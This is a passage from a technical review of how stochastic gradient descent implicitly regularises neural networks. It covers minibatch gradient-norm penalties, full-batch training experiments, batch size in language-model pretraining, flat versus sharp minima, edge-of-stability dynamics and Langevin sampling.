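Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks of various widths on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared those that fitted the training data exactly, each at the point in training when its test accuracy was highest. Networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. This is only a correlation, since the learning rate affects much else in training. They therefore added the penalty explicitly when training a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose by more than 12%.

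### Minibatches

A step on one minibatch is an ordinary gradient step on that minibatch's loss. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) explains that the derivation above therefore gives a local penalty on the squared norm of that minibatch's gradient. But the next step uses a different minibatch, so these separate flows do not join into one. Smith and colleagues solved this by analysing a whole epoch, or pass through the data, as one unit.

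Let an epoch consist of $m = N/B$ minibatches that together contain every example once, with losses $L_k$, gradients $g_k$ and Hessians $H_k$ at the starting weights. To second order, the epoch moves the weights by

$$-m\eta\nabla L + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}H_j g_k.$$

The first term is the same in whatever order the minibatches come. The second depends on the order, because each minibatch meets weights that the earlier ones have already changed. Averaged over all orders, each pair of minibatches comes equally often either way round, so the double sum becomes $\tfrac12\left(m^2H\nabla L - \sum_k H_kg_k\right)$. Gradient flow on $L$ for a time $m\eta$ produces the part with $m^2$. What remains is the effect of a penalty, and the average epoch follows the gradient flow of

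$$\tilde{L}(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_k(w)\|^2.$$

Averaging also over the ways of dividing the data into minibatches splits this penalty in two:

$$\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4B}\cdot\frac{N-B}{N-1}\,\mathrm{tr}\,C(w).$$

The first part is the penalty of full-batch gradient descent. The second contains the trace of $C(w)$, the sum of the variances of the per-example gradients, so it favours weights at which these gradients are similar. For four examples with gradients 1, 3, −2 and 2, the whole penalty is $\eta/4$ times 1 for the full batch, 2.17 for batches of two and 4.5 for batches of one. With small batches, the second part dominates and depends on the ratio $\eta/B$. Consistent with this, different batch sizes in the experiments of Smith and colleagues reached similar test accuracy when this ratio was the same, as long as the batches were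 not too large.

Unlike the full-batch penalty, the minibatch penalty can move a minimum. For two examples with losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $2(w+1)^2$, the average loss is lowest at $w = -0.6$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the penalised loss is lowest at $-0.641$. If SGD reshuffles the examples every epoch, averaging over the two possible update orders shows that the mean end-of-epoch value of $w$ settles at $-0.652$. The penalty predicts the direction of the shift and about four fifths of its size. In the interpolation case, every minibatch gradient vanishes at the global minima, so the penalty does not move them.

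The derivation assumes one epoch of sampling without replacement at a constant learning rate, and it describes the average over shuffles, not the path of any single run. It also requires $m\eta$ to be so small that its cube is negligible, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. Their best learning rate on CIFAR-10 was $2^{-6}$ at a batch size of 32. An epoch then has about 1,560 steps, so $m\eta$ is about 24. Since the neglected terms also contain the curvature of the loss, the expansion is reliable only along directions where the loss is very nearly flat.

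Their experiments suggest that the formula is useful well outside this range. They trained a small Wide-ResNet, another image classifier, for 6,400 epochs at a learning rate of $2^{-9}$ and added the penalty explicitly, with a coefficient $\lambda$ in place of $\eta$. Test accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 2^{-6}$, which was also the best learning rate without the explicit penalty. With the explicit penalty, the same learning rate maximised both training and test accuracy, whereas without it the best rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best rate for training accuracy.

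A second experiment separated the effect of the penalty from that of the noise. It replaced each step of size $\eta$ with $n$ steps of size $\eta/n$ on the same minibatch. To first order, this leaves the noise unchanged but makes the penalty $n$ times weaker. On a larger Wide-ResNet, with the learning rate tuned for each $n$ and the number of passes through the data held fixed, test accuracy fell from 93.5% at $n = 1$ to 88.8% at $n = 16$. Explanations based only on the noise level, or "temperature", do not predict this drop.

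### Training without minibatch noise

If minibatches help only through the penalty and through easier optimisation, full-batch training with the penalty added should do as well as SGD. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The SGD baseline, with batches of 128, reached 95.70% validation accuracy, while full-batch training with the same settings reached 75.42%.

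| Training | Passes through the data | Weight updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with slow warm-up | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping as well | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With penalty and doubled learning rate as well | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Same, penalty on blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

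Closing the gap took considerable tuning. Geiping and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually to 0.4 over 400 steps, then lowered it to 0.1. They clipped any gradient with a norm above 0.25 to limit the sudden jumps in loss that full-batch training produced. Doubling the learning rate helped only once the penalty was in place. With the same settings, a ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121 all exceeded their SGD baselines.

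Longer training and clipping recovered more than 18 of the 20 missing points, which suggests that ordinary full-batch training does badly on CIFAR-10 mainly because it optimises badly. The penalty and the larger learning rate it allowed added the last 1.8 points. Adding the penalty to SGD made little difference to its accuracy (95.81%), as expected if SGD already has the penalty's benefit.

These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. The full-batch run, now deterministic, reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset.

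Good generalisation on this task therefore does not require random gradients. However, the experiment did not remove minibatches entirely. The penalty sums squared gradient norms over fixed blocks of 32 or 128 examples, so it still depends on how gradients differ within the training set, which also determines the size of SGD's noise. Splitting the data into minibatches appears to matter much more than drawing them afresh, since SGD still reached 95.25% accuracy when the minibatches came in the same order in every epoch. Geiping and colleagues attribute most of the small drop in accuracy to batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activations using statistics of the current batch.

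The result also does not establish how minibatch noise helps ordinary SGD. A deterministic penalty can replace the noise, but the noise may help in ways other than by acting as this penalty.

### Training that sees each example once

CIFAR-10 classifiers train on the same images hundreds of times, but language models usually see most of their text only once during pretraining, the first phase, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). When text isn't repeated, every minibatch is a fresh sample, so the batch size affects only the accuracy of each gradient estimate.

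Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared training on repeated data with training on fresh data. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on C4, a collection of web text. The repeated-data runs used only 50,000 images or about 100 million tokens. In those runs, large batches reduced the test loss faster at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss. With fresh data, large batches had the lower loss at every number of steps. A third comparison, on ImageNet, agreed, but it is weaker evidence because its "single-pass" runs made ten passes with random alterations of the images.

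Noise could still have led the small-batch runs to different solutions. To test this, Vyas and colleagues switched runs from small to large batches partway through. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that used large batches throughout, usually with a delay. After the switch, a network's predicted probabilities on test data differed from those of a large-batch network about as much as the predictions of two separate large-batch runs differed from each other. They conclude that single-pass SGD follows a noisy version of the path that gradient descent would take without noise.

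Vyas and colleagues also prove that SGD follows the same path on average as gradient descent on a quadratic loss, but the theorem assumes that the noise has the same size at every setting of the weights. In that case $\mathrm{tr}\,C(w)$ is constant, so the minibatch part of the penalty has zero gradient and the noise could not have changed the average path. The main evidence therefore comes from their experiments. Regularisation can help even when there is no fixed training set to overfit, since weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m in a single pass. An implicit penalty could have helped too, but their runs show no sign that it did.

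Later results on language models are mostly consistent with this, although some look at first like a benefit from noise. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens and measured its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) on held-out text.

| Batch size, in sequences of 512 tokens | SGD with momentum | Adam |
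|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30.76 | 28.77 |
| 256 | 33.08 | 28.20 |
| 1,024 | 65.94 | 29.36 |

Srećković and colleagues found that SGD did far better with small batches, but they had fixed the number of tokens, so the smallest batches allowed about 40,000 updates and the largest about 2,500. When they trained for more steps, SGD with large batches improved greatly, so they describe it as slow to converge. Adam's perplexity varied by only about 4% and was lowest at the middle batch size, which suggests that any regularising effect of noise was small. SGD could even outperform Adam in a billion-parameter model, with batches of 16 and 850,000 steps.

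Batch size matters even less over a moderate range if the learning rate is tuned for each size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best loss after 10.4 billion tokens differed by at most 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and a batch of 2 million came within 0.004. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that increasing the batch size during training gave a final loss 0.0053 lower than using small batches throughout, with 43% fewer steps. Using large batches from the start gave the worst loss. That pattern fits the view that batch size is a matter of efficiency, with noisy steps that use little compute being good enough early on and more accurate steps being worth the extra compute later.

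*Nexus* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It finds that, at equal pretraining loss, models of 1 and 3 billion parameters trained using Adam with weight decay performed better downstream when the batch size was halved from 256 to 128, mainly early in training. Measuring only pretraining loss would not reveal such an effect. The smaller batch also slowed training severely, so it was not the better choice overall.

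Noise seems to matter again when text is scarce and training has to repeat it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that validation loss in this setting is lowest at an intermediate batch size, smaller than in typical pretraining. It names implicit regularisation by gradient noise as the likely cause, which would match the repeated-data runs of Vyas and colleagues.

### Noise and large steps

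A deterministic run matched SGD on CIFAR-10, and single-pass training works well without any visible benefit from noise. Minibatch noise therefore fails as a general explanation of why networks generalise, although some accounts hold that it does so by keeping them away from bad solutions. Small batches still act as a useful regulariser when data repeat and nothing else supplies the same penalty. For the sampling view, these results matter mainly to Mandt and colleagues' claim about one long run, which depends on minibatch noise. They suggest that the stationary distribution of such a run is not what makes networks generalise.

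The penalty's effect is harder to assess when steps are large. On the loss $\lambda\theta^2/2$ with $\eta\lambda = 1.5$, each step multiplies the weight by $-0.5$, so gradient descent converges while crossing the minimum every time. A gradient flow on one weight cannot cross a minimum, and the corrected flow predicts a factor of 0.07 instead. The series behind the penalty stops converging once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 1, while gradient descent remains stable up to 2. Full-batch training of networks often runs close to its stability limit, a regime called the edge of stability, and the loss spikes in Geiping and colleagues' runs are a symptom of it. Smith and colleagues leave open whether such oscillations contribute to the benefit of small batches.

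Noise may also carry a run from one valley to another. The penalty concerns the average path, so it cannot describe such moves. Barrett and Dherin note that, at learning rates where their approximation holds, full-batch descent stays in the valley where it starts. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a two-dimensional loss with a misleading minimum that is deeper and broader than the one that generalises well. SGD still settled in the better minimum, where gradients varied less between examples, and had a lower average test loss than gradient descent with or without added Gaussian noise. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), Blanc, Gupta and colleagues derive another penalty, which arises from random noise in the training labels and persists at zero training error.

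It is uncertain whether noise moves real networks between valleys in this way. Geiping and colleagues matched SGD's accuracy without noise, but networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Their result therefore does not show that training with and without noise produces the same functions, or produces them at the same rates, which a comparison with a posterior requires.

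## Flat and sharp minima

According to a popular account, gradient noise drives the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss and into wide ones, and networks from wide valleys generalise better. The usual measure of narrowness is the sharpness $S(w)$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. At a minimum with sharpness $S$, moving the weights a distance $\delta$ in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by about $S\delta^2/2$. Researchers also use the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), the highest loss within a small box around the minimum, or the volume of the surrounding region in which the loss stays low.

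### Two arguments for flat minima

In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber connected flatness with description length. At a flat minimum we can round the weights coarsely without losing performance, so we can store the network in few bits, and models with short descriptions are supposed to generalise well. If the loss has curvature $\lambda$ along one weight and we accept a rise of $\epsilon$ in the loss, the stored value may be wrong by up to $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$. Quadrupling the curvature halves this margin, so the weight takes one more bit to store. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that, according to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, a short description also requires a minimum to be equally flat for each weight.

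The other argument concerns posterior mass. Near a minimum $w^*$ whose curvatures $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are all positive, the posterior is roughly Gaussian, and the probability it gives to that valley is proportional to

$$p(w^*)\,e^{-N L(w^*)}\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{N\lambda_i}}.$$

If two minima have the same loss and prior density, but one has four times the curvature in each of ten directions, the flatter one has $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times the probability mass. A sampler would therefore end up near the flatter minimum about a thousand times as often as near the sharper one, even though both are equally good by the training loss that an optimiser minimises.

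Both arguments use the same quantity, because the number of bits needed to locate the low-loss region is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of the prior that the region occupies. Both also need the premise that the rules behind real data tend to have short descriptions or high prior probability, so Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection to simplicity arguments applies to both.

### The large-batch experiments

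The main early evidence came from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They used Adam to train six networks from five random starts each, at batch sizes of 256 examples and a tenth of the training set. Every run continued until the loss stopped improving. They estimated sharpness by searching around each minimum for the largest rise in training loss, allowing each weight to change by at most 0.001 times the sum of its absolute value and one. They expressed this rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the minimum.

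| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
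| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy exceeded 98% in every case, so failure to fit the data explains little of the generalisation gap. The large-batch minima were between 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. The loss around them rose steeply in only a small subspace, about 5% of the whole space in the example Keskar and colleagues give, so they did not resemble cones.

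In a second experiment, Keskar and colleagues saved the weights of a small-batch run after each of 100 epochs and continued training from each saved point with large batches. Runs continued from the first few epochs still ended in sharp minima with poor accuracy, while those continued from later epochs ended in flatter minima and generalised better. They concluded that noisy gradients first move the weights into a flat valley, after which large batches can complete the training.

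A result in their appendix fits this account less well. When they trained the deep CIFAR-10 network on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images, large batches reached 90.26% test accuracy and small batches 89.82%. The gap had vanished, but the large-batch minimum still had a sharpness of 469. Later work closed the gap in other ways. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), one group traced it to the smaller number of updates in large-batch training and eliminated it by training for more steps. Another group scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, raised it gradually at the start of training, and lost no accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images. The original experiments therefore show that sharpness and test error rose together as the batch grew, but not that one caused the other.

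### The rescaling objection

The earlier model that predicts $abx$ shows why sharpness alone cannot determine generalisation. Its loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, and at any exact fit the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At any point on the curve $ab = 1$, the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 in the direction along the curve, and its other eigenvalue is $a^2 + b^2$. The sharpness is therefore 2 at $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 at $(10, 0.1)$. But both settings give the same function, so their predictions on new data are identical.

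Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues made this objection for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. They proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, this rescaling can make any minimum with a non-zero Hessian arbitrarily sharp. Measuring volume instead of curvature doesn't help, because every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers belongs to a connected low-loss region of infinite volume. Similarly, in the two-weight model, the strip where $ab$ lies within $s$ of 1 has height $2s/a$ at each positive $a$, so its total area is infinite.

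Sharpness could still predict test error among the weights that training reaches, because the objection doesn't show that training ever reaches these artificially sharp copies. The posterior argument also still holds if it is corrected to add up the posterior mass of all the weights that compute a given function. Unlike the width of the valley around a single point, that total doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, provided that the prior changes along with them. The Gaussian formula above also fails when an eigenvalue is zero, so one uses the learning coefficient instead.

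Adaptive sharpness fixes the rescaling problem by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size, which amounts to replacing each Hessian entry $H_{ij}$ with $H_{ij}|w_i||w_j|$. In the two-weight model, every entry becomes 1 at every exact fit with positive weights, so $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both have an adaptive sharpness of 2. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues show in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) that the measure is also unaffected by the main rescalings of ResNets and, at least approximately, of vision transformers.

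### The edge of stability

Rescaling does affect gradient descent, because a minimum is stable only if its sharpness is below $2/\eta$, the same limit as for the quadratic loss earlier. With a learning rate of 0.1, this limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at $(1,1)$ but not at $(10, 0.1)$.

A run that starts near an unstable minimum may still find a stable one. From $(5, 0.21)$, next to a minimum with sharpness 25, gradient descent at this learning rate overshoots further at each step. The loss climbs from 0.001 to 8.4 within 12 steps before the run settles at an exact fit with sharpness 12.8. A run from $(10, 0.11)$ diverges. The learning rate therefore determines which minima of equal loss gradient descent can settle in.

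Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of neural networks during full-batch training. While the sharpness was below $2/\eta$, it tended to rise, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it crossed $2/\eta$, the weights began to oscillate with growing amplitude and the loss rose, as it would on a quadratic. On a quadratic, training would then diverge, but in the networks the sharpness stayed at or just above $2/\eta$, and the loss kept falling over long stretches while fluctuating over short ones. They found this in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer trained on text. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training because the loss curves less once the classifier is confident.

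Training with a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below the limit would be very slow. Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow for a VGG, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas it took 329 steps with a learning rate of 0.16. In another run, they cut the learning rate from $2/200$ to $2/300$ partway through training. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit, so the larger learning rate had been keeping it from rising.

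Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the runs do not diverge. Suppose the weights alternate between $\bar{w} + xu$ and $\bar{w} - xu$, where $u$ is the direction of greatest curvature and $x$ the size of the oscillation. To third order, the average of the two gradients is

$$\nabla L(\bar{w}) + \frac{x^2}{2}\,\nabla S(\bar{w}).$$

Descending this average gradient lowers the sharpness as well as the loss, and the effect on the sharpness grows with the square of the oscillation. Let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, and $\alpha = -\nabla L \cdot \nabla S$ the rate of progressive sharpening. The dynamics are then approximately

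$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \|\nabla S\|^2\,\frac{x_t^2}{2}\right).$$

While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises at a steady rate. When $y$ becomes positive, $x$ starts to grow. Once $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\|\nabla S\|^2$, the sharpness falls until $y$ is negative. The oscillation then dies away and the cycle begins again. Damian and colleagues point out that the equations have the form of a predator–prey model. A quadratic loss has constant curvature, so $\nabla S$ is zero and nothing stops the divergence.

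Gradient descent makes ordinary progress in the directions that do not affect sharpness, so it approximately minimises $L(w)$ subject to $S(w) \le 2/\eta$. The analysis assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue is unstable at a time.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes the same regime by deriving a smooth curve, called a central flow, for the time-averaged weights instead of following each oscillation. When there is one unstable direction, the curve follows the averaged gradient above, with $x^2$ set to hold the sharpness at its limit. The loss along the curve falls steadily even while the measured loss goes up and down. The derivation is informal, but the curves accurately predict the smoothed losses of several practical architectures. In the same paper, the gradient-norm penalty was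 slightly more accurate than gradient flow in the stable regime but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. For large steps, the limit on sharpness therefore describes gradient descent better than the penalty does.

All this happens without minibatch noise, so it belongs to the optimisation side of the question. It does not guarantee a precise final sharpness on every loss. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that runs on matrix factorisation often end well below $2/\eta$, as the run from $(5, 0.21)$ did. The formula for the limit also fails for some optimisers. *The Road Taken* (2026) trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full batches and found that AdaGrad, an adaptive optimiser, operated at 1.42 times the predicted limit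 with a learning rate of 0.01 and 21 times with 0.1.

With minibatches, the sharpness does not settle at any fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches both lower it. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes batch sharpness, which Andreyev and Beneventano proposed as a replacement. It averages a directional curvature over minibatches.

### Drift along a set of exact fits

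Noise can lower curvature even when the steps are small and the training loss is already zero. Ordinary minibatch noise vanishes at an exact fit, so theorists usually study this effect with label noise, which adds a fresh random error to the training labels at every step. In the two-weight model, suppose the label is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. As before, each step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1-\eta^2 r^2$, but $r$ is now the error relative to the noisy label, so $r^2$ is 0.25 even when $ab$ is exactly 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the difference between $a^2$ and $b^2$ therefore shrinks by at least 0.25% per step on average and halves within about 280 steps. A run that starts at $(3, 1/3)$, where the sharpness is 9.1, drifts towards $(1,1)$, where it is 2.

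The mechanism resembles self-stabilisation, with noise in place of instability. For squared loss and small steps, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ makes the weights fluctuate around an exact fit with a variance of about $\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$ in every curved direction. Averaging the gradient over these fluctuations adds a third-order term, and the result is the gradient of

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(w).$$

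$L$ is constant along the set of exact fits, so only the second term affects the weights there, and they drift slowly towards a lower trace. Blanc and colleagues' penalty, mentioned earlier, is an early result of this kind.

The drift can also change predictions. For example, suppose a model with a pair of weights for each input, $a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2$, has one training example with input $(1, 2)$ and target 1. At an exact fit, the trace is $a_1^2 + b_1^2 + 4(a_2^2 + b_2^2)$. For given coefficients $w_1 = a_1b_1$ and $w_2 = a_2b_2$, the smallest possible trace is $2|w_1| + 8|w_2|$. Among the exact fits, which satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$, this value is lowest at $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0)$. The linear model trained from zero on the same example reached $(0.2, 0.4)$. For the new input $(1, 0)$, the lowest-trace fit therefore predicts 1 instead of the linear model's 0.2.

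One can read this drift as optimising a second objective, because the trace of the Hessian is a function of the weights that one can write down before the run. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) describes the drift as a flow that lowers a regulariser along the set of exact fits. Where the flow stops, the gradient of the regulariser is a linear combination of the gradients of the constraints, which is the first-order condition for a constrained minimum. In the two-weight model, label noise drives $a^2 - b^2$ to zero, so the weights end up on the line $a = b$. A posterior with a Gaussian prior would instead spread them along the whole curve $ab = 1$ and give that line a probability of zero.

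*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tested the drift on networks that had reached 100% training accuracy but generalised poorly. The runs used batches of 256 and flipped labels at random with probability 0.2. SGD with label noise moved from a solution found by full-batch gradient descent to a flatter one, and matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD. It came within 1% of that accuracy when it started from a deliberately bad solution.

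This is good evidence that label noise can move training from bad fits to good ones, but minibatch SGD alone would have stayed at an exact fit. The theory is also narrow. According to Cohen and colleagues, existing analyses of SGD's time-averaged path apply only in limits such as a vanishing learning rate, and only when the loss is already near zero.

### Whether flatness predicts test error

Large steps and some kinds of noise lower curvature, but whether this explains generalisation depends on how well flatness predicts test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, from a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. They used adaptive sharpness, so the rescaling objection does not apply to their results.

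Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 56 vision transformers of the same architecture, which other researchers had trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of data augmentation, weight decay and dropout. They measured the sharpness of every model on the same training images, without augmentation, and ranked the models by sharpness and by test error. The rank correlation was close to zero or negative, both on ImageNet and on altered versions of it. A negative correlation means that sharper models tended to make fewer errors. They obtained similar results for other networks, including language models fine-tuned on a text-inference task. Sharpness mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or harm generalisation depending on the task. That may also explain the earlier large-batch results, since batch size is one such setting.

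Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of training data. They trained one network on 60 MNIST digits and another on all 60,000, which include the 60. Both networks fit the 60 digits, so both are minima of the loss on that small set, and their flatness on it can be compared. To estimate the volume of each basin, Fan and colleagues moved the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and recorded the distance at which the loss on the small set reached 0.1.

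The network trained on 60 digits had a larger basin than the one trained on all the digits, but its test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained on 50 images also had a larger basin than one trained on the full set, and its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 75.5%. The volume estimates are rough, because they count only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach and because a few long directions dominate the average in high dimensions. The ordering of basin sizes still held for different loss thresholds and for as few as 50 directions.

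In the same study's other comparisons, flatter minima generalised better. On a fixed MNIST training set, smaller batches led to larger basins and higher test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which minimises the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights, also produced larger basins and slightly better accuracy. When Fan and colleagues trained networks on extra images with wrong labels, the networks reached minima that had small basins and generalised badly. Most sharp minima therefore probably generalise badly, although the best minimum of a small dataset's loss may also be sharp.

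This result is consistent with the posterior argument. Under that argument, a sampler given 60 digits would usually return a network from a large basin, but that network need not be better than one chosen using another 59,940 digits. More data shrinks the basins of networks that misclassify the new examples, so the good solution occupies a larger share of the remaining volume. Fan and colleagues propose the same explanation, based on the volume hypothesis.

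Flatness has a harder time explaining some results from training on a fixed dataset. When Fan and colleagues trained a network on modular arithmetic for 5,000 epochs instead of 500, its training loss hardly changed and its test accuracy rose greatly, but the volume of its basin fell steadily throughout. They suggest that the final network is simple in a way that flatness does not capture, because it uses the cyclic structure of the problem.

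Theory does not guarantee in general that flat minima generalise well, either. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) proves that, even for smooth convex losses, flat minima of the training loss can have a large expected loss on new data while sharp ones generalise optimally. It also proves that a sharpness-aware version of gradient descent can converge quickly to a flat minimum that generalises badly. These proofs use worst-case constructions, but sharper minima can also generalise better in ordinary training. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports large-scale experiments in which weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) often led to sharper minima, which could also have better accuracy and calibration. The paper attributes this to the function that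 the network learns, since a tighter decision boundary can require greater curvature even when the classifier makes no mistakes on new data.

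## Sampling with gradient noise

The first sampling claim is that SGD with a constant learning rate samples from the posterior, in the sense that the weights a single run visits late in training follow the posterior distribution. Such a sampler would favour flat valleys whether or not flatness predicts test error. Mandt and colleagues derived the conditions under which the claim holds. Their argument is easiest to follow by comparison with Langevin dynamics, a process from physics that samples from a known distribution.

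### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. One step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\nabla L(w_t) + \sqrt{2T\eta}\;z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a fresh list of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the constant $T$ is the temperature. In physics, the equation describes a particle that a force pulls downhill while molecules collide with it from all sides.

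Strictly speaking, the name refers to the limit of very small steps. One unit of time takes $1/\eta$ steps, and the variances of the independent noise terms add up, so the noise contributes a total variance of $2T$ however small the steps are. The minibatch noise in SGD, by contrast, has a variance per step proportional to $\eta^2$, so its total variance shrinks with $\eta$, and only gradient flow remains in the limit.

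A single run is unpredictable, but the probability density $p(w,t)$ of the weights over many runs changes smoothly. It obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla L) + T\,\nabla^2 p.$$

The first term moves probability downhill, and the second spreads it out, as heat spreads through metal. The two flows cancel everywhere if $T\nabla p = -p\,\nabla L$, which is true of the density

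$$p_T(w) = \frac{e^{-L(w)/T}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the total probability one. This is the stationary distribution of Langevin dynamics.

With cross-entropy loss and a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-NL(w)}$, so Langevin dynamics samples from it at $T = 1/N$. With 50,000 training examples, increasing the training loss by 0.0001 lowers the posterior density by a factor of about 150. At other temperatures, the dynamics sample from a tempered posterior, which is called hot if $T > 1/N$ and cold if $T < 1/N$. Any other prior adds a term $-\frac{1}{N}\log p(w)$ to the loss, which for a Gaussian prior is ordinary weight decay.

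The stationary distribution exists only if $Z$ is finite. When a classifier can separate its training data, the loss tends to zero as the weights grow, so $e^{-L/T}$ has infinite total mass under a flat prior and the weights spread out indefinitely. A Gaussian prior prevents this.

### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Each Langevin step needs the gradient on the whole dataset, which is expensive. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced it with a minibatch gradient. Scaled for the average loss, the update of their method (SGLD) is

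$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\Big(g_t - \frac{1}{N}\nabla\log p(w_t)\Big) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta_t}{N}}\;z_t.$$

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds only independent Gaussian noise to SGD, with variance $2\eta_t/N$ in each weight. The prior's gradient is weight decay or something similar. The learning rate shrinks on a Robbins–Monro schedule, but the added noise makes the run produce samples from the posterior instead of settling at a point.

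Minibatch noise is still present, but it fades. If a single example's gradient has variance $c$, minibatch noise adds a variance of $\eta_t^2c/B$ per step. Its ratio to the variance of the injected noise is

$$r = \frac{\eta_t N c}{2B},$$

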